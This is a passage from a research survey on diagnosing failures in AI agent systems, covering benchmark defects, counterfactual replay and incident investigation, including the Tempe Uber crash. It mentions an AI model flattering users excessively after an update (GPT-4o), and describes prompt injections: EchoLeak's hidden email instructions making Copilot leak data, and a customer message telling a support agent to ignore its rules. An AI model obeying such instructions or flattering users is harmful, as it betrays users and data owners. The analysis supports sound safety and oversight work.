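Defects are also common outside software repair. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) found 92 disagreements between automatic evaluators and human experts across 496 tasks that require an agent to use tools. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major defects in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. The defects in mathematics were mostly in the instructions, while just over half of those in safety and alignment were in the evaluation. Environment defects were more common in tasks that needed complicated software to run.

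Those rates are rough. When an earlier Claude model audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers had fixed independently. Ten of its 24 findings didn't exactly match any of the 21 defects, though some of the ten may also have been real.

How much a benchmark's defects matter depends on what the results are used for. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. Someone could have used the faulty version to choose between agents, but would have overestimated how many failures were the agents' own.

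### Sorting failures automatically

Expert review is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate deciding whether a failure is due to the agent or the task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Jesse Hu, Pratyush Shukla and Ke Huang had people sort failures on a software benchmark into agent limitations and task defects, such as ambiguous descriptions, tests that give inconsistent results and broken environments. Agreement was near-perfect (a kappa of 0.929). Another version of the paper reports a kappa above 0.84 on a sample of 158 across two benchmarks. The rate of task defects differed significantly between those benchmarks.

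Their automated system, AutoTriage, uses a language model to investigate each failed run. They tried three models with three levels of access: the text alone, read access to the files, and a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where the model could also run code and rerun tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreement on about 92% of failures, compared with 96% for the human annotators. Running code didn't help every model equally.

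Weaker models consistently attributed too many failures to the task, producing plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause. Using such a model to clean up a benchmark would discard real failures and make the generator look better than it is. Using it to filter training data would also remove useful examples. Attributing a task's defects to the agent is harmful too, because training then discourages behaviour that may have been correct.

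The bias can also go in the opposite direction, so that translation errors are counted as agent failures. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, automatically attributes failures to the translation, the verifier or the agent. Fluent speakers confirmed 84 of the 91 agent-failure labels they reviewed. For Japanese, however, they agreed with only 68% of all labels, because they traced several supposed agent failures to bad translations.

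Suspecting that a task is defective is easier than identifying the defect. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested an automated auditor against defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. The auditor named the right defect in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection, whatever the stated reason, overstated detection by up to 54 points.

### A study that withheld its main result

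Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, planned to test whether language models write better security tests for chip designs when the prompt spells out the security requirements. For each of 31 designs, they prepared four versions with a security flaw, 124 in all. A model had to write a verification plan, which lists inputs to apply and outputs to expect. The plan would get credit for each flawed version it rejected, if it also accepted the correct design. Using three models, four kinds of prompt and five repetitions for each design gave 1,860 calls.

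The models' provider accepted 1,857 of the responses, which met the required format, but only nine satisfied the rules of the software that would run the plans. The instructions to the models had left out one of those rules, which concerned resetting the circuit. An earlier three-call trial checked the format but not the reset rule, and even the response prepared for the trial as a known-good example broke that rule.

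Xiao and colleagues had planned to score every failed call as zero. That would have made the models look almost unable to detect flaws, when they had mainly failed to follow a rule they had not been given. The researchers identified the mismatch before looking at results by model or prompt. They withheld the comparison between prompts and chose not to analyse the nine valid plans separately.

A simple program without AI, working from a handwritten template, found 36 of the 124 flaws with plans of 32 steps and 78 with plans of 128 steps, which is evidence that the flaws were detectable. This helps to locate the fault in the connection between the models and the testing software, but it doesn't show how well the models would have done with the right instructions.

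### What to check before comparing the parts

One complete run of the known-good response would have exposed the problem before the 1,860 calls. The experiments above suggest an order that puts such cheap checks first:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Grade the stored output again, and then run the whole system again. If the same output gets a different verdict, the tests or the environment are unstable. If the verdict holds but a new run succeeds, the system's own behaviour varies.
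2. **Run a known-good solution.** It must pass through every stage that the system's output went through. If it fails, the generator and the verifier are not yet suspects.
3. **Run other good solutions and some bad ones.** A correct solution written differently can reveal a test that is too strict, and a plausible wrong one can reveal a test that is too weak.
4. **Compare the generator with the verifier.** Use only tasks that have passed the first three checks, or whose defects someone has repaired.

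Repeated runs matter because single results are noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. To guard against similar noise in the grading, Aggarwal and Hu reran the original tests and counted a repair as wrongly rejected only if its published failure recurred.

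Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. The third check is still necessary because a reference solution can pass a very unfair test. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests accept the original repair but reject other correct ones, because developers wrote those tests with the original repair in mind.

The type of defect determines how much work the analyst must repeat. Terminal-Bench adopted a rule for version 4.0 of its benchmark that also suits frozen candidate pools. If the task description, tools, time limit or computing resources change, the agents must run again, because they might have acted differently. If only the grading changes, regrading the stored outputs is enough. The same update raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, so that the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Under a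 tighter limit, failures caused by a slow machine could have been attributed to the generator.

In the invented example, repairing the strict check and regrading the stored candidates would restore the correct split, with a coverage loss of 20 tasks and a selection loss of 10. Discarding the ten defective tasks would instead give losses of 20 and 8, because it would also remove two real verifier errors. An analyst who investigates only failures will miss the weak check's errors, because all 15 of the wrong answers it accepted are among the system's 85 apparent successes.

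## Replaying failed runs with one step changed

Once the tests, the task and the environment have passed these checks, an analyst can find out whether a particular step caused a failure by changing it and running the rest of the system again. This method, called replay, applies counterfactual substitution to a single run:

1. **Restore.** Return the system and its environment to their state just before the chosen step.
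2. **Change.** Replace the recorded action with a different one.
3. **Continue.** Let the same system carry on by itself, several times, since its choices are partly random.
4. **Run a control.** Restore the same state, repeat the original action, and let the system continue the same number of times.
5. **Compare.** Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate after the change.

A replay experiment needs a control because a system that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable outcomes are in three multi-agent systems that carry out tasks on the web. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They also repeated 536 failed runs from the beginning without any guidance, and 6.9% succeeded within three attempts.

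In some of those successes, the change did not fix the original error. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The system didn't find the data in either run, but in the repeat it guessed 30%, which happened to be the accepted answer.

### Restoring the state

Luan and colleagues rebuild a run from its log. They restart the system, and whenever it calls a model or a tool, their software checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded response. From the chosen step on, calls go to the real models and tools. This works only if the system's own code always reacts the same way to the same responses, and if someone has reset any outside websites or databases. Replaying runs this way reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. The live part can still differ from the original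 run. In one case, Wikipedia's servers answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because of too many requests.

A log of messages is not enough to replay a run with one step changed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) couldn't use the published Who&When logs in *DoVer*, so they reran the tasks and saved a checkpoint at every step. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) rebuilds a state by repeating the recorded clicks and keystrokes. The replay sometimes diverges from the original run, for instance because a window opens more slowly. The study retried up to three times, and its results cover only the runs it could restore.

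A restored state can match the saved one and still fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, but their continuations diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. Saving the position made all 24 continuations match the original run.

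The divergences never changed the final grade in that experiment, which used a fixed program instead of a language model. Such an error also has less effect on a comparison between a changed step and its control, because both start from the same restored state. It matters more for the claim that the restored state is the one in which the recorded failure happened.

### Redrawing a decision

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on everything the agent has seen so far. The method allows five changes at a step:

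- redraw the action from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to another model from that step onwards

Attribution relies mainly on the first of these. The method keeps every action before step k, resamples the action at step k, runs the agent from there many times, and measures how much the probability of a bad outcome changes. The paper contrasts this with AgenTracer, which replaces an action with a known correct one.

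Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so an early step can wrongly appear to have caused the failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the lookup changes the outcome, but only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose redrawing has a statistically clear effect, called the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision, since redrawing any later step still ends in a refund.

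This rule can miss a verifier's error if the verifier makes it every time. Suppose a verifier approves a faulty program just before the system submits it. If the verifier would reject the same program 40% of the time, redrawing its verdict often prevents the failure, and the rule attributes the failure to the verdict. If the verifier always approves that program, redrawing has no effect, and the search moves back to the generator. Forcing a rejection instead of redrawing the verdict avoids this problem.

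Changing one step at a time also fails when two steps cause a failure only jointly. Suppose the outcome is bad only if both steps go wrong, as they did in the recorded run, and each goes wrong with a small probability q when redrawn. There are two ways to measure the effect of one step:

- **Keep the other step wrong.** Redrawing this step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to q. Each step has an effect of 1 − q, and the two effects add up to nearly 2.
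- **Redraw the other step as well.** The probability of failure is q if this step stays wrong and q² if it doesn't. Each step has an effect of q − q², and the two effects add up to nearly 0.

The Shapley value averages the two measurements, giving each step (1 − q²)/2, or about one half when q is small. In Shah's simulated test, the total effect was 0.91, which implies that q was 0.3 and each step's exact share was 0.455. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and close to zero for a third step that did not contribute to the failure.

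Shah validated the method only on simulated causal models like this one. It is not meant for tools with real side effects, such as irreversible payments.

### When a repair counts

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more generous rule. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step of a failed run, and a step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures on four benchmarks. According to the paper, most repaired runs have one or two responsible steps.

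Another of its experiments suggests that the rule can flag far more steps than that. For 100 failed runs on GSM8K, the model proposed five corrections for each of 825 steps. At least two of the five succeeded on 615 steps, or about six per run. With three proposals instead of five, the rule would still flag at least 90% of those steps on average. A solution to a school mathematics problem is unlikely to contain six separate mistakes. More probably, changing one step can make up for a mistake in another, so the rule finds steps where a repair is possible, whether or not those steps were wrong.

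Two other features of the method could inflate the count. On three of the four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a language model predicted the outcome of each correction without the system running it. On the fourth, MBPP, the system ran the corrected programs, and only 82 steps in 100 runs had two or more successful corrections. The model proposing corrections also had the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer made almost no difference on GSM8K, but it lowered the success rate of corrections by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions. The paper's precision measure can't show whether the count is inflated, because it counts a flagged step as correct if a correction succeeded, which is the same test that flagged it.

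The rule also lacks a control. When Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed agents' own actions at random steps of failed runs, changing nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time (*ReplayRCA*). The table shows how often a useless change would pass as a repair at that success rate. DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, edits a message, resumes the run three times, and requires at least two successes. *VERSE* (2026), which replays coding agents in a fresh copy of the original software, requires a second success to confirm the first.

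| Rule | Source | Chance that a useless change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three proposed repairs succeeds | Bonagiri and colleagues | 62% |
| At least two of three runs succeed | Ma and colleagues | 19% |
| Both of two runs succeed | *VERSE* | 8% |

These figures are based on the assumption that every step has the same chance of recovery. If some runs recover easily and others never do, the first figure is too high and the other two are too low. Recovery also depends on the task, as shown by the 6.9% success rate of three complete reruns on the web tasks.

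A failed repair can be ambiguous too. Between 29% and 67% of the DoVer tests on web and general-assistant tasks were inconclusive, depending on the dataset, often because the agent didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, a browsing agent couldn't follow the new instruction to jump to the bottom of a page because it had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edited instructions solved three of the inconclusive cases. They also found that quite different edits could each repair the same failure, which is a further reason not to look for a single decisive step.

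### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

Canale and Soulis turned replay into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office where agents handle late-delivery refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads a whole failed run, picks one step and supplies a replacement action. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step, checks that it reproduces every observation exactly, and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues alone. The software deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement to keep the diagnosing model from passing advice to the agent.

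The score, called causal repair, is

success rate over 5 continuations after the replacement − success rate over 5 continuations after the original action

Canale and Soulis say that earlier methods lacked such a paired control, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that one of them, REFLECT, had already used placebo controls.

The benchmark contains 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. Each comes from a task that the agent failed at least twice in three fresh attempts. When the researchers replayed each run from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the agent recovered at most 20% of the time.

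Of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. Replaying the original action at random steps scored −0.6 points, so the control removed the 27.7% of successes that were unrelated to a diagnosis.

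In one failure, the agent paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when it sent the original. Two models went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order, which led to three successes, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund just before the email, and all five continuations failed. Three of five succeeded when the agent repeated the original refund, so this diagnosis scored −60 points.

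Always choosing the last step does well on some label-based benchmarks but did badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

The researchers also ranked the models by how often they agreed with a label. There were no human labels, so the label for each failure was the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with it most often (87% of failures) but came only eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. This is weak evidence that the two measure different abilities, because a correlation of this size among 13 models could easily be due to chance, and the repair ranking is itself noisy. Individual diagnoses that chose the consensus step did have better results, with an average repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for those that chose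 another step.

Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective repair from a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnosing model can earn full credit either for making the agent read the policy or for correcting the payment. Someone who wants to know why agents fail would also need root-cause labels.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

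In a second test, a supervising model followed each run as it unfolded, without knowing how it would end. Before every irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but could intervene only once per run. The test mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that had succeeded. For the four models used in both tests, the table compares causal repair on the same 62 failures.

| Model | After the fact | As live supervisor | Difference |
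|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant (95% confidence interval −23 to −5). The model intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it didn't lose points by missing failures. It intervened earlier than the other supervisors, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. The agent still had to make the critical decision itself afterward and could repeat its mistake. A significant difference in one model out of four is too little to show that explaining and preventing failures are generally different skills, but it is a reason to test a live supervisor on live runs.

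The paper lists several other limits. All the runs come from one simulated environment, and a single small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two leading models would take about 84 failures. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and raising it for Claude Haiku 5.5 added 15.2 points. Each model diagnosed each failure only once, although GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when asked again.

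The results may also not carry over to stronger agents. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a more capable one, 210 attempts produced three repeated failures, and in all three the agent usually succeeded when they replayed the run.

### Changing the proposal or the verdict

To apply replay to a generator and a verifier, an analyst can change the proposal in one branch and the verdict in another, each with its own control. In the earlier invented log, the generator writes a faulty program at step 3 and the verifier approves it at step 10. In Shah's terms, the analyst changes the program by forcing a different action at step 3. The analyst changes the verdict at step 10 by replacing a tool result if the verifier is a test suite, or by forcing an action if it is another agent.

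Every step after the change has to run again. If the analyst supplied a correct program but kept the recorded approvals, the replay would not show whether the verifier rejects correct work. The counts below are invented and assume 20 continuations per branch.

| Branch | Task solved | Wrong program delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, original program (control) | 2 | 16 | 2 |
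| Step 3, correct program | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 10, original approval (control) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Step 10, rejection | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Correcting the proposal raises the share of solved tasks by 75 percentage points, while correcting the verdict raises it by 45. Correcting the verdict does more to reduce the share of wrong programs delivered, lowering it by 85 points compared with 75 for correcting the proposal. Rejection under the corrected verdict stops most bad programs, but the generator manages to repair its work only nine times out of 20. The two effects overlap, as in the earlier examples, so dividing the failure between the generator and the verifier would require another branch that changes both.

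Replacing the verifier's output with a bare rejection tests only the effect of the verdict. If the rejection also explains how to fix the program, part of any gain comes from the advice, which a real verifier might not be able to give.

Rerunning the verifier on the same program measures how often it accepts this particular error. If it approves the program in all 20 reruns, it probably has a blind spot, and running it again won't help. If it approves the program in eight, the recorded approval was partly bad luck, and a second check could have caught the error.

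### Faults that belong to neither part

A replay can attribute a failure only to the parts of a run that it can change. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated agents that resolve payment problems. In a typical case, a customer's payment goes through, but the confirmation message never reaches the agent, and the agent closes the order. A method that can change only the agent's actions will find that shipping the goods would have avoided the loss, and will attribute the loss to the agent's decision not to ship rather than to the missing message.

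Sharma's method can also restore individual messages that the infrastructure dropped, delayed or reordered. Let L(π, w) be the loss of agent π in the actual world w, let w₀ be the same world with every message repaired, and let π* be the best agent that uses no hidden information. Then

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the infrastructure, the second is the effect of the agent's decisions, and the last term is the loss that even the best agent would have had. The terms always add up to the total loss, but the first two can be negative. One simple agent, which shipped at the first sign of payment, lost less on average with the faults than without them, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping too early.

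Sharma planted known causes in 545 cases, 365 of them in the infrastructure. The method limited to agent actions inevitably attributed all 365, and $114,383 of losses, to the agent, because it could not identify a message as the cause. Repairing messages one at a time avoided 82% of the losses that the infrastructure caused. It failed when two faults were each enough to cause the loss, as the but-for test does. Searching for the smallest set of messages to repair together avoided all the infrastructure losses, with an average of 2.3 replays per case.

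The agents in this study are fixed programs, so a single replay gives an exact answer. With language models, each branch would need repeated runs. The same omission could still mislead someone who replays a generator and a verifier. If a test report gets lost on its way to the verifier, and the analyst can change only the proposal and the verdict, the analyst will wrongly attribute the failure to one of those two.

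## Investigating incidents in deployed systems

Replay works when an investigator can restore the system's earlier state and grade the new outcome. Both may be impossible once an agent has caused harm outside a test. For example, nobody can restore the state before an agent sent an email that the recipient has since read. There is usually no answer key to show what the agent should have done, and the logs may be incomplete or already deleted. An investigator also can't tell from a single incident how often the verifier accepts errors of that kind, because the rate depends on the errors it caught as well.

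The companies and people who hold the evidence may have a stake in what an investigation finds. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that developers have full access to their own systems but little incentive to share some of what they find. Public databases of AI incidents accept cases involving any company, but they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which lack the logs an investigator needs. Two crashes of the same autonomous vehicle might look alike in a database, even if one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign.

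### A chain of causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, which trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. They sort the causes of an agent's incident into three groups:

- **System factors** are choices made in development, such as the training data, the standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and filters).
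- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them. The framework therefore lets investigators record more than one cause, whereas many labelled datasets require a single decisive step. For example, if a filter in the scaffolding fails to stop an agent's mistaken action, an investigator can record the filter's failure as a system factor and the agent's mistake as a cognitive error.

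EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates what investigators can learn from public information. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. Two checks in the scaffolding had failed, one that should have caught the malicious input and one that should have blocked the harmful output. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that the assistant could read.

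The cognitive error is uncertain. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say the public advisories leave out the details needed to determine which. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

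Even a developer with full access may struggle to find the cause of a failure. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together caused the problem. Undoing them one at a time might not have identified the fault, just as repairing one component at a time can miss a joint effect.

### What to record

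Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of records. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including guardrails and any model that evaluates another model's responses. System documentation covers versions, settings and changes. Tool records show what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, and its state before and after the agent used it.

For a generator and a verifier, the earlier experiments suggest which details matter most.

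| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate, including the rejected ones | Whether the generator had also produced a safe alternative |
| Every verdict, with crashes and timeouts marked separately | Whether a verifier approved the action or never judged it |
| Exactly what the verifier received | Whether it misjudged the action or lacked information |
| Versions and settings of the models, prompts, tests and tools | Whether a recent change introduced the fault, and what a replay must reproduce |
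| Every override, with the person's role, the time and the information shown | Whether someone reversed a correct rejection, and how long they had to decide |

A log should also record which of several approvals allowed an action to proceed. Many systems act unless someone intervenes, so the log should distinguish a person's approval from the absence of an objection.

Such logs contain private information, and storing them costs money. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements that the company would store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation requires it, and keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial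 decisions. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the full versions available to investigators on request.

Even a complete log doesn't fully explain an incident, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its actions. Investigators have to treat that reasoning as a claim and check it against other evidence.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had unusually good records when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while a human operator sat at the wheel to monitor the software and take over in an emergency.

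In this report's terms, the software was the generator and the operator was the verifier. The operator didn't approve each manoeuvre, so looking away had the same effect as accepting whatever the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
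| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing her tracking history at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged as the operator took over | Began to steer |

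The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing dangerous manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the delay, the software would brake hard only when that could prevent the collision, not to reduce its severity. Uber relied on the operator to handle the cases the software couldn't.

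The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works
- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
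- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing

The NTSB did not name the misclassification or the braking design in this statement, although it criticised both in its findings. It reasoned that an experimental system will have limitations, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This resembles Halpern and Hitchcock's use of norms to select causes, because the software's errors were to be expected, whereas watching a television programme at the wheel broke Uber's rules.

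The but-for test is less selective. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a version of its software from six months after the crash began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

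Volvo and Uber were each simulating their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, separately recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The operator's inattention, the deactivated braking system and the driving software were therefore each probably but-for causes of the crash.

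The NTSB's data also allow a rough calculation of the one-second delay's effect. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference because the build-up limit also restricted the braking.

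### Why the operator wasn't watching

The records also show how Uber had weakened its human check. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to monitor the road and one to take notes on the software's performance. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after introducing a tablet that simplified note-taking. The NTSB concluded that this increased the operator's workload and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have spotted the danger or reminded the operator to pay attention.

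Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash. While the car was moving on that trip, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

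The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails. In earlier experiments with language models, better generators made errors that were harder to detect. The error in Tempe was easy to see, but the mostly reliable generator (the software) had made the verifier (the operator) less likely to look. A false acceptance rate measured while an operator knows that researchers are watching could therefore be far lower than the rate in deployment.

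The investigation also shows the value of records from more than one source. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. A streaming service's records showed a programme playing throughout the trip. Uber supplied data from its driving software, and investigators compared the overlapping parts with data from Volvo's recorders.

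Uber, Volvo and the Arizona transport department were all formal parties to the investigation. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. That probably makes it easier for interested parties to cooperate.

### How much responsibility a human checker bears

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over.

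Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, use a formula called ResQu to estimate how much a human contributes. Let Y be what the automated system indicates and X be what the human does. Then

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the human's action, a measure of how uncertain it is. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the system indicated. Responsibility is 0 if the human always follows the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the human acts independently of it. Suppose a system recommends approval in half of all cases, and a reviewer departs from its recommendation 10% of the time, whichever way it recommends. The reviewer's responsibility is 0.47.

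Douer and colleagues applied the formula to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, a control-room operator starts an automatic wash. A faulty sensor sometimes reports a full container as empty, and the wash then ruins the milk. These false reports happen about once a month across 30 containers, so 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Operators estimated that their memory of which containers were full was right about 90% of the time.

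Washing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to inspect an empty one costs 750 in lost production. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that it is false is only 0.22%. The expected cost of washing is about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for inspecting. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's responsibility is zero.

Douer and colleagues described to five dairy staff a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned the operator in the case little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, assigned high responsibility, and several held the operator fully responsible. Five people can't show how common this disagreement is, but it is the pattern that Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes.

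The zero also depends on what the operator knew. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. An inspection becomes worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, so the supervisor's knowledge would probably have justified one. But the supervisor was busy elsewhere and the information didn't reach the operator, which is a fault in how the control room worked rather than in the operator's decision.

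ResQu is also limited as a measure of blame because it counts any departure from the system's advice as a contribution, so a reviewer who overrules the system at random scores higher than one who sensibly follows it. Douer and colleagues avoid this by calculating what an ideal operator would do, but an investigator using a real reviewer's records would have to separate useful corrections from mistakes.

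The dairy result doesn't apply to Tempe. The software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, so an ideal operator would have relied on her own view of the road. The actual operator therefore had a real opportunity to change the outcome, unlike the dairy worker. But Uber had given her little supervision and a task that people are known to perform badly.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which the AI decides alone unless it asks a person for help. They call an error avoidable if a person deciding alone would have got the case right, and assign responsibility for avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for requesting help. If a person would have made the same error, they hold the person responsible when the AI asked for help, and the AI and the designer responsible when it didn't.

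Under this scheme, the Tempe crash would count as avoidable, and responsibility would fall on the software and its designers, not on the operator. In its probable cause, the NTSB instead attributed the crash to the Uber operator because the operator had a duty to monitor the road continuously, whether or not the software asked for help. An investigator therefore has to establish what the human checker was supposed to do before deciding whether the check failed.

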